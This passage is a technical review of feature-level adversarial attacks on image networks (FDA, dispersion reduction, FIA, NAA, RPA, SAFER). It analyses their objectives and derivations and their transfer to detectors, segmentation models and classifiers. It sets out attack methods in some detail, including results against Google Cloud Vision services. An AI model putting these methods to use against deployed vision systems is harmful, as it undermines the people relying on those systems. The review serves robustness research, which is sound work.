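Ganeshan and his co-authors also attacked style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The original method uses a trained network's features to search for an image with the content of one picture and the style of another. In their examples, photographs attacked with PGD still produced good stylised images, but those attacked with FDA produced images that lost the shapes and edges of the objects. *Artwork Protection Against Neural Style Transfer Using Locally Adaptive Adversarial Color Attack* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the effect as distorted content with the style unchanged, and adds that FDA's changes to the photograph are slightly visible.

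A second test used a network trained to restyle any photograph in a single pass. The attackers computed FDA on this network's own activations, so the test shows that the objective works without a classifier, but not that the damage transfers. Ganeshan and his co-authors argued that PGD cannot attack such a network because it has no class scores. This is true of PGD with a label loss, but an attacker could still run PGD on the difference between the stylised images. They also knew of no earlier study of adversarial attacks on style transfer, but *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review of the field, had already shown a perturbed photograph whose content was hard to recognise after stylisation.

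The evidence from style transfer is much weaker than the evidence from captioning because it consists of selected pictures. Ganeshan and his co-authors gave no scores for either test, and the pictures don't show how often the attack works or how it compares with PGD on average.

### Beyond the known backbone

The researchers' university, IISc, described the work as "the first attack to show task-agnosticity" in an article titled *FDA*, although NRDM had harmed a detector and a segmentation network a year earlier, without labels and using a source model that neither network used. The captioning result is still strong evidence for the narrower claim that a label-free attack on a known backbone can ruin a different task built on it, even after the developers have trained the backbone further.

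Knowing the backbone was probably essential. When Ganeshan and his co-authors tested FDA at ε = 16 on classifiers other than the source model, it largely lost its advantage over label-based attacks. With VGG-16 as the source, FDA fooled Inception-v3 on 90.9% of images and PNASNet on 85.3%, compared with 90% and 88% for MI-FGSM. With ResNet-152 as the source, FDA's rates were 56.6% and 44.1%, below MI-FGSM's 61% and 52%.

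*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* reran FDA on one middle layer instead of all of them and got similarly mixed results. With images crafted on Inception-v3, FDA fooled Inception-v4 on 42.4% of them, about the same as MI-FGSM (41.6%) and well below NRDM (60.3%). With images crafted on VGG-16, it fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 64.0%, better than NRDM but worse than MI-FGSM. So choosing a direction for the disruption did not reliably improve transfer between architectures.

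Captioning systems with other encoders show the same limit. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP at ε = 16 and tested them on models with different encoders. CIDEr fell by 43% on MiniGPT-4, but by only about 5 to 6% on mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL. Perturbations can also have little effect on an encoder derived from the one they were computed on. When LLaVA used an adversarially trained copy of CLIP, perturbations computed on the original CLIP at ε = 8 lowered its score only from 102.4 to 100.4. Show and Tell's encoder remained vulnerable after two million steps of ordinary training, so the kind of further training appears to matter as well as the starting network.

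## Dispersion reduction (2020): flattening one feature map

Dispersion reduction (DR), which Lu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020, makes the activations in one middle layer as equal as possible. FDA goes further and aims to reverse which activations are strong and which are weak. The idea for DR comes from photography, where lowering a picture's contrast makes the objects in it hard to tell apart. Lowering the "contrast" of a feature map should similarly make the objects hard for later layers to recognise.

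Lu and colleagues tested cross-task transfer more widely than the NRDM and FDA papers did. They also gave a short derivation of why flattening should harm any task. The derivation is sound but limited, because it explains a fall in confidence better than it explains a wrong answer.

### The algorithm

The attack measures dispersion as the standard deviation of all the values in one feature map. In layer conv3-3 of VGG-16, this reduces 802,816 activations to one number. The attack then repeats the usual steps of computing the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels, moving the pixels against the gradient, and clipping the result.

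In the main experiments, Lu and colleagues used ε = 16, a step size of 4 and 100 steps. The printed algorithm subtracts the gradient itself, but a step size of 4 suggests they moved each pixel by a fixed amount, as in signed-gradient attacks. A pixel can then reach the limit ε in four steps. The first version of the attack, in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), instead used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel to its recent gradients.

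DR needs no labels. Unlike NRDM, it can start from the clean image, because the standard deviation of the feature map already has a non-zero gradient there. On VGG-16, both attacks use the same layer. For Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, Lu and colleagues also picked layers near the middle after comparing several depths.

Unlike the two earlier attacks, dispersion reduction (DR) minimizes the standard deviation of the feature map. If the four channels from before, (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), are the whole feature map, their standard deviation is 2.04. It drops to zero when all four equal 2, and no further change can improve the objective. Raising the dog's-ear channel to 8 would improve NRDM's objective but worsen DR's, because it increases the standard deviation.

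Unlike FDA's score, standard deviation also depends on scale. Halving every activation, to (2.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75), halves the standard deviation without changing the pattern. DR can therefore reduce the standard deviation by shrinking all the activations as well as by making them more equal. Lu and colleagues describe the effect in both ways, as a loss of contrast and as a suppression of activations that leaves the image "featureless".

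### How flattening lowers a score

To explain why the attack should work, Lu and colleagues reduce a network to two parts. The first produces a list of n activations, a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The second computes a score for each class c, called a logit, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

z_c = w_c · a

Write ā for the mean of the activations. The derivative of their standard deviation with respect to one of them is

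∂Std(a)/∂aᵢ = (aᵢ − ā) / ((n − 1) · Std(a))

This is positive for activations above the mean and negative for those below it. A step of size α against the gradient therefore lowers the strong activations and raises the weak ones, each in proportion to its distance from the mean. Multiplying the change by the weights of class c gives the change in that class's logit:

Δz_c = −α · Cov(w_c, a) / Std(a)

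Cov is the covariance, which is positive when larger weights tend to fall on larger activations. So if the network recognises a dog because its "dog" weights are large where the activations are strong, flattening lowers the dog's logit. In the example, suppose the object's score equals the first channel, so its weights are (1, 0, 0, 0). The covariance is then 1, and each small step lowers the score by 0.49α.

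The formula in the 2020 paper has an extra factor of 2√(n − 1), which looks like a mistake because the gradient in Jia and colleagues' first version lacks it. The factor changes the size of the predicted effect but not its sign, and the argument depends only on the sign.

The derivation holds for any internal quantity z_c that a task relies on, such as the response of a unit that detects text, and not only for class scores. Lu and colleagues therefore conclude that the attack is agnostic to tasks and loss functions.

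### Lower confidence, same ranking

The conclusion assumes that the covariance is positive whenever the logit is large. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because the logit has two parts:

w_c · a = (n − 1) · Cov(w_c, a) + n · w̄_c · ā

where w̄_c is the average weight of class c. A class whose weights are all 1 scores 8 on the example, and it still scores 8 after complete flattening, because it responds only to the total. Flattening harms classes that depend on the pattern of activations. Most useful classes presumably do, but a large logit alone does not establish it.

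A more serious gap is that a classifier's answer depends on which logit is largest, and the derivation follows only one. Suppose the attack moves the four channels halfway to their mean. They become (3.5, 1.5, 1.25, 1.75). If each channel is the score of one class, the object's score has fallen from 5 to 3.5, and its lead over the fourth channel has halved, from 3.5 to 1.75. It is still in first place. In general, when every activation moves a fraction t of the way to the mean, the lead of class c over class j becomes

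(1 − t)(z_c − z_j) + t · n · ā · (w̄_c − w̄_j)

If the two classes have the same average weight, the second term is zero. The lead then shrinks steadily without changing sign, so the label stays the same until the features are completely flat. The label changes earlier only if the rival class has a higher average weight.

A detector is more vulnerable than a classifier because it usually discards any box whose confidence is below a threshold. In the example, the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the object a probability of 0.94 on the clean features. The probability falls to 0.71 halfway to the mean and to 0.47 three quarters of the way. At that point, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would drop the object, while a classifier with the same features would still name it correctly.

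Segmentation networks have no such threshold, but most have a "background" class, and flattening can similarly push an object's score below the background's. Lu and colleagues leave out the constant that a real network adds to each logit. Flattening does not affect this constant. Suppose the background's score comes mostly from its constant and stays at 4. If the object's score falls from 5 on clean features to 3.5 at the halfway point, the predicted class changes from the object to background.

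This explanation is inferred from a linear model with four activations, not measured. It is complicated by the fact that mAP depends on how a detector ranks its boxes across many images. If flattening lowered every score equally, the ranking would stay the same, and mAP would fall only because some boxes dropped below the threshold. Still, the explanation fits the sample outputs in the supplement, where objects disappear from the detection and segmentation results. Lu and colleagues call this a "vanishing attack" and add that DR was especially effective on smaller objects, though they give no separate scores for these.

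The derivation also does not cover transfer, because it concerns only logits computed from the source model's flattened features. A detector with its own backbone computes its own features from the perturbed pixels. Whether these also become flatter depends on the shared-feature hypothesis, which is not part of the derivation and does not follow from it. The derivation is therefore relevant to harming several tasks that share one backbone, but not to harming models with unrelated backbones.

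### Raising the dispersion instead

If dispersion reduction worked only because it lowers the dispersion, an attack that raised the dispersion should be harmless or even help the model. Increasing the example's spread by half gives (6.5, 0.5, −0.25, 1.25), and the object's lead over the fourth channel grows from 3.5 to 5.25. *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification* (Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol, 2021) maximises the standard deviation of a middle layer, with a budget of 16 and 200 steps, to attack detectors and segmentation networks on COCO images.

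Amplification beat reduction in most of the set-ups tested, by slight to fairly large margins. The segmentation network DeepLab was among the clearest cases. Both attacks also did more damage than FGSM and its iterative version.

Haleta and colleagues suggest that amplification is easier than flattening within a fixed budget. Many channels tend to be high where others are low, so flattening has to bring their values together, while amplification only pushes them further apart. In their account, the harm comes from activations unlike any the later layers received in training, so those layers cannot extract anything useful from them.

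That explanation could also apply to DR, because an unnaturally flat feature map is outside the training distribution too. Part of DR's damage may come from this rather than from the covariance term, in which case the derivation would correctly describe one effect but not the main one.

Lu and colleagues also tried flattening only the strongest fifth of the activations on VGG-16. Faster R-CNN's mAP was then 18.1, compared with 2.9 when they flattened the whole map, and YOLOv3's was 44.6 instead of 21.2. The strongest activations can all become equal and still be far above the rest, so most of the damage seems to require closing the gap between strong and weak activations.

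Location within the feature map mattered much less. Another variation flattened only the activations inside a box half the map's height and width, placed where the activations were strongest, and discarded pixel changes outside the matching part of the image. This confined the perturbation to a quarter of the image, yet Faster R-CNN scored 3.2 and YOLOv3 21.6, almost as low as under the full attack.

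### Results on detection and segmentation

For the main experiments, Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on three ImageNet classifiers (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152). They tested the perturbations on five detectors, using 1,000 validation images from COCO and 1,000 from PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 object classes. They name three segmentation networks as targets but report scores for two, DeepLabv3 and FCN.

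The competing attacks, PGD, MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-DIM, all use a classifier's label loss. TI-DIM is DIM with a smoothed gradient, which approximates the average gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image. The table averages the published scores over the three source models and both image collections. Every attack uses ε = 16 and 100 steps of size 4.

| Target model | Backbone | Measure | DR | TI-DIM | DIM | MI-FGSM |
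|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | mAP | 32.3 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | mAP | 10.1 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 15.1 |
| SSD | MobileNet | mAP | 8.8 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 16.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | mAP | 5.5 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | mAP | 7.1 | 9.0 | 14.4 | 13.3 |
| DeepLabv3 | ResNet-101 | mIoU | 23.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.1 |
| FCN | ResNet-101 | mIoU | 16.6 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 23.3 |

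DIM's average on Mask R-CNN includes a score of 44.6, which is far from the others and may be a misprint. Without it, DIM would be closer to TI-DIM but still behind DR.

DR gave the lowest score in 25 of the 30 detection cases, where each case is one combination of source model, detector and image collection. For segmentation, Lu and colleagues count 11 wins out of 12, but their table shows ten. Both losses were on VOC images with DeepLabv3, where MI-FGSM beat DR by 0.2 points with VGG-16 as the source model and TI-DIM beat it by 0.4 with ResNet-152. DR's scores averaged 12.8 mAP for detection and 20.0 mIoU for segmentation.

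The pattern was similar on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, where DR won 17 of 21 cases. Two of its four losses were on YOLOv3 and the other two on DeepLabv3.

Jia and colleagues had already tried the attack on four Google Cloud Vision services, whose networks they could not inspect, using 100 images per task. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 lowered the image-labelling service's accuracy to 23%, compared with 39% for DIM and 41% for MI-FGSM. Accuracy was measured against the service's own answers on the clean images.

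None of these comparisons includes another feature attack, so they cannot show that flattening is better than simple distance. NRDM's published results allow a rough check, since Naseer and colleagues used the same source model, layer and budget. On COCO, RetinaNet scored 5.16 under NRDM and 5.3 in Lu and colleagues' test of DR, while Mask R-CNN scored 9.7 and 3.2. The model versions, the images and perhaps the scoring differed, so the RetinaNet scores show little more than that the two attacks are in the same range, and the Mask R-CNN scores are weak evidence for DR.

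### Giving every attack the same number of steps

The paper's headline comparison is more favourable to DR than the table above. It compares DR's 12.8 mAP with 16.7 for TI-DIM, and DR's 20.0 mIoU with 25.9 for DIM. Lu and colleagues ran each label-based attack twice, once with the 20 small steps its designers recommended and once for longer, with DR's settings. The baseline averages include both runs, while DR's average includes only the longer one.

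With only the long runs, TI-DIM averages 14.7 mAP and DIM averages 23.3 mIoU. DR's lead falls from 3.9 points to about 2 for detection and from 5.9 to 3.3 for segmentation, which makes its scores 13% and 14% lower than those of the best baseline. The paper's introduction gives 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU, but even the pooled averages give only 23% for both.

The long runs are the fairer comparison. Lu and colleagues found that extra steps did not make the label-based attacks overfit when the target was a detector, although they can when the target is another classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) later also used long runs in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, with 100 steps of size 4 for every iterative attack they compared, including DR.

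DR does have an advantage in speed. The supplement reports results for DR with 20 steps of size 1 on COCO images, for the four detectors other than SSD. Averaged over the three source models, DR scored 10.9 after 20 steps and 9.7 after 100, where lower scores mean more damage. TI-DIM, the strongest label-based attack, scored 14.6 and 11.4. DR therefore did slightly more damage in 20 steps than TI-DIM did in 100. An attacker with plenty of computing time gains less from choosing DR.

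The advantage also held at a smaller perturbation budget. Lu and colleagues ran every attack for 20 steps of size 1 with ε = 8, using each of the three source models to attack YOLOv3 and DeepLabv3. DR lowered the score most in five of the six cases. With VGG-16 as the source, for instance, it lowered YOLOv3's score to 31.5, while MI-FGSM, the best of the other attacks, lowered it to 34.7.

### The YOLOv3 exception

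All five of DR's losses in the 30 detection cases were on YOLOv3. Its only win on that detector was on COCO images with Inception-v3 as the source model, at 24.2 against 27.1 for TI-DIM. The one loss at ε = 8 was also on YOLOv3.

YOLOv3 is the only one of the five detectors with a DarkNet backbone, which suggests that flattening transfers less well to that design. If so, the result would weaken the case that DR works across unrelated backbones, because three of the four detectors on which it always won use a ResNet-50.

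The difference between YOLOv3's backbone and a ResNet cannot explain why YOLOv3 resisted DR, because SSD's backbone is not a ResNet either. SSD uses MobileNet, a light network built for phones, and DR won all six cases on SSD, by larger margins than on any other detector. When the attacks were generated on VGG-16 from VOC images, SSD scored 8.2 under DR and 14.9 under the next best attack. YOLOv3's DarkNet-53 is, if anything, closer to a ResNet than MobileNet is, since it is a deep stack of ordinary convolutions with shortcut connections.

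The short runs suggest that a resistant backbone does not explain DR's results on YOLOv3. After 20 steps on COCO images, DR was ahead of TI-DIM from all three source models, VGG-16 (21.2 to 25.8), Inception-v3 (24.8 to 32.1) and ResNet-152 (24.3 to 27.9). After 100 steps, TI-DIM had a narrow lead from VGG-16 and ResNet-152, because it had gained between five and six points while DR had barely improved. At least on COCO, DR transfers to YOLOv3 well enough to lead early, but this is the detector on which label-based attacks catch up. On VOC images, DR trailed TI-DIM by 3 to 7 points at the end, and Lu and colleagues report no short runs for DR.

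Each unusual backbone appears in only one detector, so the experiment cannot separate the backbone's effect from that of YOLOv3's other differences, such as its head, training and handling of image size. Isolating the backbone's effect would require testing the same detection head on several backbones.

### A re-test with clean scores

*Cross-Task Attack* (Zeng, Gong and Jiang, 2024) reports the clean VOC scores missing from the original experiments. It uses DR with default settings as a baseline for its own attack, with the full VOC validation set for detection and segmentation and 10,000 ImageNet images for classification. S²I-FGSM is a label-based attack that randomly alters the image's frequency content before computing each gradient. All the perturbations in the table have ε = 16.

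| Target model | Measure | Clean | Random noise | DR | S²I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | mAP | 59.4 | 53.7 | 38.0 | 33.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | mAP | 51.2 | 44.7 | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| DeepLabv3 | mIoU | 76.3 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| FCN | mIoU | 70.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 | 38.5 |
| VGG-19 | accuracy | 72.9 | 65.7 | 46.2 | 0.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | accuracy | 80.8 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 0.6 |

DR clearly harmed every model more than random noise did, which confirms that the attack transfers across tasks. But it was much weaker than in the original experiments, and the label-based attack was stronger in every case.

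YOLOv3 is barely an exception in this test, where it lost 36% of its clean score and Faster R-CNN lost 40%. Its score under DR is almost the same as the 38.2 that Lu and colleagues measured on VOC images perturbed using VGG-16. Faster R-CNN's results differ far more, with a score of 2.8 in their test and 30.9 here. It may therefore be more important to explain why the other detectors collapsed in their test than why YOLOv3 held up.

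Image size is one possible reason. Lu and colleagues produced their perturbed images at 224 by 224 pixels for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and at 299 by 299 for Inception-v3. If they passed these small images straight to the detectors, some of the detectors may have scored poorly even without an attack. This would also help explain why all the attacks seemed weaker when generated on Inception-v3, whose images were larger. Without clean scores at those sizes, nobody can tell how much of the drop in performance came from the perturbation.

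The classification results fit the argument that flattening lowers confidence more readily than it changes labels. DR caused about four fifths of the drop that S²I-FGSM caused on the two detectors, but only 37% on the classifier VGG-19 and 20% on the classifier Inception-ResNet-v2. The four-channel example predicts the direction of this contrast. Its size is uncertain, because the accuracies below 1% under S²I-FGSM are unusually low for a perturbation that transfers from a separate network.

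Zeng and colleagues attribute DR's weakness to feature extractors that differ greatly between tasks and models. That amounts to rejecting the shared-feature hypothesis, but their results do not justify rejecting it. DR removed more than a third of a detector's mAP without labels or access to the detector, so it must exploit something that the detector and the surrogate network have in common. However, an attack using a classifier's label loss removed even more mAP, so a feature objective is not the only way to exploit what they share.

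## Feature Importance-aware Attack and its successors: suppressing the channels that matter

NRDM, FDA and DR select which activations to change based on the activations alone, without measuring whether they affect the network's answer. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* introduced the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) in 2021, which uses the score of the correct class to measure this. FIA and the attacks that build on it transfer between classifiers better than most earlier feature attacks, but they are no longer label-free.

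### The objection to distorting everything

Training pushes a classifier to use any signal that raises its accuracy. "Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks" argues that a classifier therefore learns faint, noise-like patterns as well as features of the object, such as a dog's ear. A second network trained on the same photographs probably learns the ear too, but learns different noise-like patterns. An attack that distorts all features equally uses part of its allowed perturbation on patterns that only the source model relies on.

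This objection applies most directly to NRDM, but it also applies to FDA, because a strong activation can belong to a pattern that no other network uses. As evidence, the FIA paper plots the gradient of the class score in layer conv3-3 of VGG-16. The plot is noisy, with large values where there is no object.

### Weights from masked images

FIA gives every activation in one middle layer a weight that reflects its effect on the correct class. It works in four steps:

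1. Make 30 copies of the clean image, and in each copy black out about 30% of the pixels at random.
2. Run each copy through the source model and compute the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the layer's feature map.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and rescale the total to length 1. The result is the set of weights, Δ.
4. Change the pixels of the clean image, within the budget, to minimise the weighted sum of the activations.

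In symbols, with l(x, t) for the logit of the correct class t, f(x) for the feature map, Mₙ for the nth random mask and C for the length of the total, the weights and the objective are

Δ = (1/C) · Σₙ ∂l(x ⊙ Mₙ, t) / ∂f(x ⊙ Mₙ)

L(x′) = Σ Δ ⊙ f(x′)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. An activation has a positive weight if raising it would raise the score of the correct class. Minimising L therefore lowers the activations that support the class and raises those that count against it. FIA minimises L with the MI-FGSM loop, keeping the weights fixed throughout.

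The masks are there to filter out the source model's peculiarities. Blacking out scattered pixels changes the fine detail of an image but preserves its outlines and general texture. Gradients for features of the object should therefore be similar from copy to copy, while gradients for noise-like patterns should vary and cancel out. Suppose three masked copies give these gradients for the four channels of the earlier example:

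| Masked copy | Dog's-ear channel | Second channel | Third channel | Fourth channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Third | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight after rescaling | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Based on the first copy alone, the fourth channel looks most important. But its gradient changes sign in the second copy, so its final weight is only 0.1 and the attack does little to suppress it.

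On the clean activations, (5, 1, 0.5, 1.5), FIA's objective is 3.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 3.4. Lowering the dog's-ear channel to 2 reduces it by 2.1, while raising that channel to 8 increases it by 2.1. The two changes score equally well under NRDM's objective. FDA raises the third channel because it is weak, but FIA lowers it because its weight is positive. FDA's reversal, (0.5, 3, 3, 3), lowers FIA's objective to 0.65. Keeping the reversal's first two values but setting the third channel to 0 and leaving the fourth at 1.5 lowers the objective to −1.

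### How close FIA is to a label-based attack

Without the masks, FIA would begin exactly like an attack on the class score. If the weights come from a single unmasked copy, the chain rule gives

∇L(x) = JᵀΔ = (1/C) · ∇ₓ l(x, t)

where J is again the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. The first signed step is then identical to the first step of an attack that lowers the correct class's logit directly. The two attacks separate only afterwards, because FIA keeps its weights fixed while the direct attack recomputes the whole gradient.

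To test how much the masks contribute, the FIA paper compares three objectives: the plain distance from the clean features, a weighted sum with weights from the unmasked image, and a weighted sum with weights from masked copies. The masked version had the highest success rate in every case, by a large margin, so class information alone does not explain FIA's success. Dropping 20 to 30% of the pixels worked best against normally trained classifiers. Dropping half made the attack much weaker because it destroyed too much of the image's structure.

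### Results on classifiers

The main experiment used the same 1,000 competition photographs as the NRDM paper, with ε = 16 and ten steps of size 1.6. It computed perturbations on each of four classifiers and tested them on six others. The table averages the published success rates over those six. PIDIM, the strongest competitor, is a label-based attack that combines DIM's random resizing with a rule that spreads any change beyond a pixel's budget to neighbouring pixels.

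| Source model | MI-FGSM | PIDIM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 36.7 | 61.5 | 43.9 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 46.6 | 65.1 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 73.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 64.6 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 66.0 | 87.3 |
| VGG-16 | 84.4 | 91.1 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 96.0 |

*Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* reports that FIA beats the best earlier attacks by an average of 9.5 percentage points on normally trained models and 12.8 on adversarially trained ones. The published rates for normally trained models give a smaller gain of 7 points, with FIA averaging 82.8% over the 24 pairs of source and target models and PIDIM averaging 75.8%. That lead ranges from 1.7 points with ResNet-152 as the source model to 12.6 with Inception-v3.

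FIA's lead over the label-free attacks is much larger, at 21 points over NRDM and 25 over FDA. Some of this lead comes from the settings, since NRDM did far better in its original experiment, which allowed more and larger steps. With VGG-16 as the source model, NRDM's original success rate was about the same as FIA's on Inception-v3 and 6 points lower on Inception-ResNet-v2. In the FIA paper's own comparison, the gap on Inception-ResNet-v2 is 35 points.

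### Neuron attribution

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it can understate a channel's importance when the class score has levelled off. Suppose the dog score rises one for one with the dog's-ear channel until the channel reaches 3, then stays flat. When the channel is at 5, the gradient is zero, although removing the ear altogether would lower the score by 3. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* calls this problem saturation and criticises FIA for it. FIA's masked copies may help somewhat, since masking can push an activation back below the level where the score flattens, but a copy with 30% of its pixels missing still shows most of the dog, so the activation may stay above that level.

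The Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) measures importance over a longer range. It starts from a black image, x₀, and brightens it into the photograph in 30 equal steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to every activation in the chosen layer, and then it averages these gradients. If yⱼ is an activation on the photograph, yⱼ⁰ the same activation on the black image, and Gⱼ the average gradient, the attribution of that activation is

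Aⱼ = (yⱼ − yⱼ⁰) · Gⱼ

In the example, suppose the dog's-ear channel rises steadily from 0 to 5 as the image brightens. The gradient is 1 for the first three fifths of that rise and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.6. The attribution is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which equals what the ear adds to the score.

This formula approximates the exact attribution, which multiplies two quantities at every point along the path, the effect of the activation on the output and the rate at which the activation is growing, and integrates the product. The exact attributions of all the activations in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the black image. But the exact method needs a separate gradient for each activation, or nearly a million per step by the NAA paper's estimate. NAA averages the two quantities separately and multiplies the averages, so it needs only one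 gradient per step.

The shortcut is accurate only if the two quantities are uncorrelated along the path. The NAA paper assumes they are, because one depends on the layers after the chosen layer and the other on the layers before it. The assumption is more convenient than justified, since both sets of layers respond to the same brightening image. The paper also suggests that the assumption helps transfer, because ignoring the link between the lower and upper layers makes the perturbation less specific to the source model.

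The attack then minimises a total in which positive and negative attributions can count differently:

W = Σ f₊(Aⱼ) − γ · Σ f₋(−Aⱼ)

The first sum covers the positive attributions and the second covers the negative ones. The number γ sets how much the negative ones count, and the functions f₊ and f₋ can give extra weight to large or small values. If the weights in the masking example were NAA's average gradients and the black image gave activations of zero, the four attributions would be 3.5, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. With γ = 0, the attack would lower the three supporting channels and ignore the second channel, which counts against the dog. With γ = 1, strengthening the evidence against the dog counts as much as removing the same amount of support.

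The NAA paper tests a range of values for γ and five kinds of function, including logarithms, squares and exponentials. Success rates were highest with γ = 1 and linear functions. With those settings, W is the sum of all the attributions, and the activations of the black image add only a constant, so NAA minimises the same kind of weighted sum as FIA and differs only in how it obtains the weights.

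NAA improved modestly on FIA when the source and target models were both normally trained. Its success rate averaged 81.4% over the 12 such pairs in its main test, compared with 78.4% for FIA. The reported margin was larger, at 10.5 points, on adversarially trained models. Surprisingly, FDA, which uses no class score, beat FIA in three of the 12 pairs. With ResNet-152 as the source, for example, FDA fooled Inception-v4 on 84.1% of images and FIA on 81.6%, but with Inception-v3 as the source, FDA trailed FIA by about 40 points.

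### Later ways of choosing the weights

Most later versions keep FIA's weighted sum and change how they compute the weights. *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (2022) randomly darkens square patches less than ten pixels wide instead of dropping single pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so dropping single pixels removes little information and adds noise. The resulting Random Patch Attack (RPA) raised success rates on normally trained models by an average of 2.9 points over the best earlier attacks.

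FIA's weights describe the clean image, but the features change as the attack proceeds. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, recomputed the weights at every step and added them to a running total, much as MI-FGSM does with pixel gradients. They multiplied the old total by 1.1 each time, so by the tenth step the weights from the clean image count about 2.4 times as much as the newest. Their average success rate over all their normally trained target models was higher than FIA's by 9.1 points with Inception-v3 as the source, 10.0 with Inception-ResNet-v2, 4.2 with ResNet-152 and 1.7 with VGG-16. FIA was already at 96% with VGG-16, which left little room for improvement.

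*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) warns that recomputed weights tend to become more dependent on the source model as an attack goes on. This may be why a momentum that favours the early weights works well. He et al. found that values between 1.0 and 1.5 worked best for the multiplier.

In *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a related criticism of fixed weights. They argued that existing feature attacks in effect move the features only one step in the direction of importance, however many times they change the pixels. FIA's objective, for example, is linear in the activations, so its gradient with respect to them is always Δ, and every pixel step pushes the features in the same direction. P2FA changes the features several times, guided by importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the altered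 features.

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) takes its feature weights from the intermediate images that an ordinary iterative attack produces while attacking the source model. The aim is to identify directly which features only the source model uses, and to give them less weight and the features that other models share more. In the 2026 benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, this attack had the highest average success rate among attacks with a modified objective.

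Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, objected that masks mostly disturb an image's broad content, while convolutional networks also rely on fine texture and edges. Their attack, SAFER, cuts each image into a grid of 25 blocks and replaces about a tenth of them with blocks from a picture of another class. It then converts the result into frequencies and mixes in a rotated copy of the frequency pattern, which disturbs the texture. SAFER derives the weights from the gradients of these altered images.

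Luo and colleagues also compared several of the attacks, using ε = 16, ten steps and 30 altered images for each set of weights. The table gives each attack's average success rate on the four normally trained convolutional classifiers other than the source model.

| Source model | MI-FGSM | FIA | RPA | NAA | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 38.7 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 47.9 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 74.9 | 80.7 |
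| ResNet-152 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| VGG-16 | 80.1 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 96.2 |

FIA improved on MI-FGSM by 15 to 38 points. Later refinements added at most 12 points in this comparison, and on VGG-16 both RPA and NAA did slightly worse than FIA. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging gradients over many altered copies of the image, and less from exactly how the copies are altered.

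### The return of the label

FIA, RPA, SAFER and the attack of He and colleagues compute their weights from the correct class's score or from a loss that includes the correct label, while NAA uses the classifier's output. None of these attacks is label-free. Using the source model's own prediction as the label, as TAP does, would still require a source model with a classification head, whereas NRDM and DR can run on a bare backbone.

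The dependence on a class also affects which features the attack damages. If a photograph labeled "dog" also shows a person, features of the person may count as evidence against "dog". FIA would then give them negative weights and strengthen them. That helps to fool a classifier, which has to choose one answer, but it could make the person easier for a detector to find. DR does not have this problem, because it flattens the whole feature map regardless of what the image shows. The effect on detectors is a prediction from the form of FIA's objective, and testing it would require perturbing images that contain several objects.

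*Attacking Transformers with Feature Diversity Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) goes further and states that a label-based attack needs a target model with the same task and categories as the source model. This is too strong, because label-based attacks also harmed detectors and segmentation networks in tests by Lu and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues. Class-based weights may therefore transfer reasonably well to other tasks, especially when the target must recognise the same object.

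The papers that introduced FIA, NAA, RPA and SAFER do not show whether these attacks transfer across tasks, because they tested only image classifiers, as did He and colleagues. The usual targets were also trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the source model. This favours an attack that removes evidence for one of those classes, and the large lead over NRDM and FDA was measured in this setting. The 2025 attack on detectors of AI-generated images applies importance weighting outside object recognition, but it computes its weights on a network that does the same job as the target, so it does not test cross-task transfer either.

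### Attentional Feature Erase and other tasks

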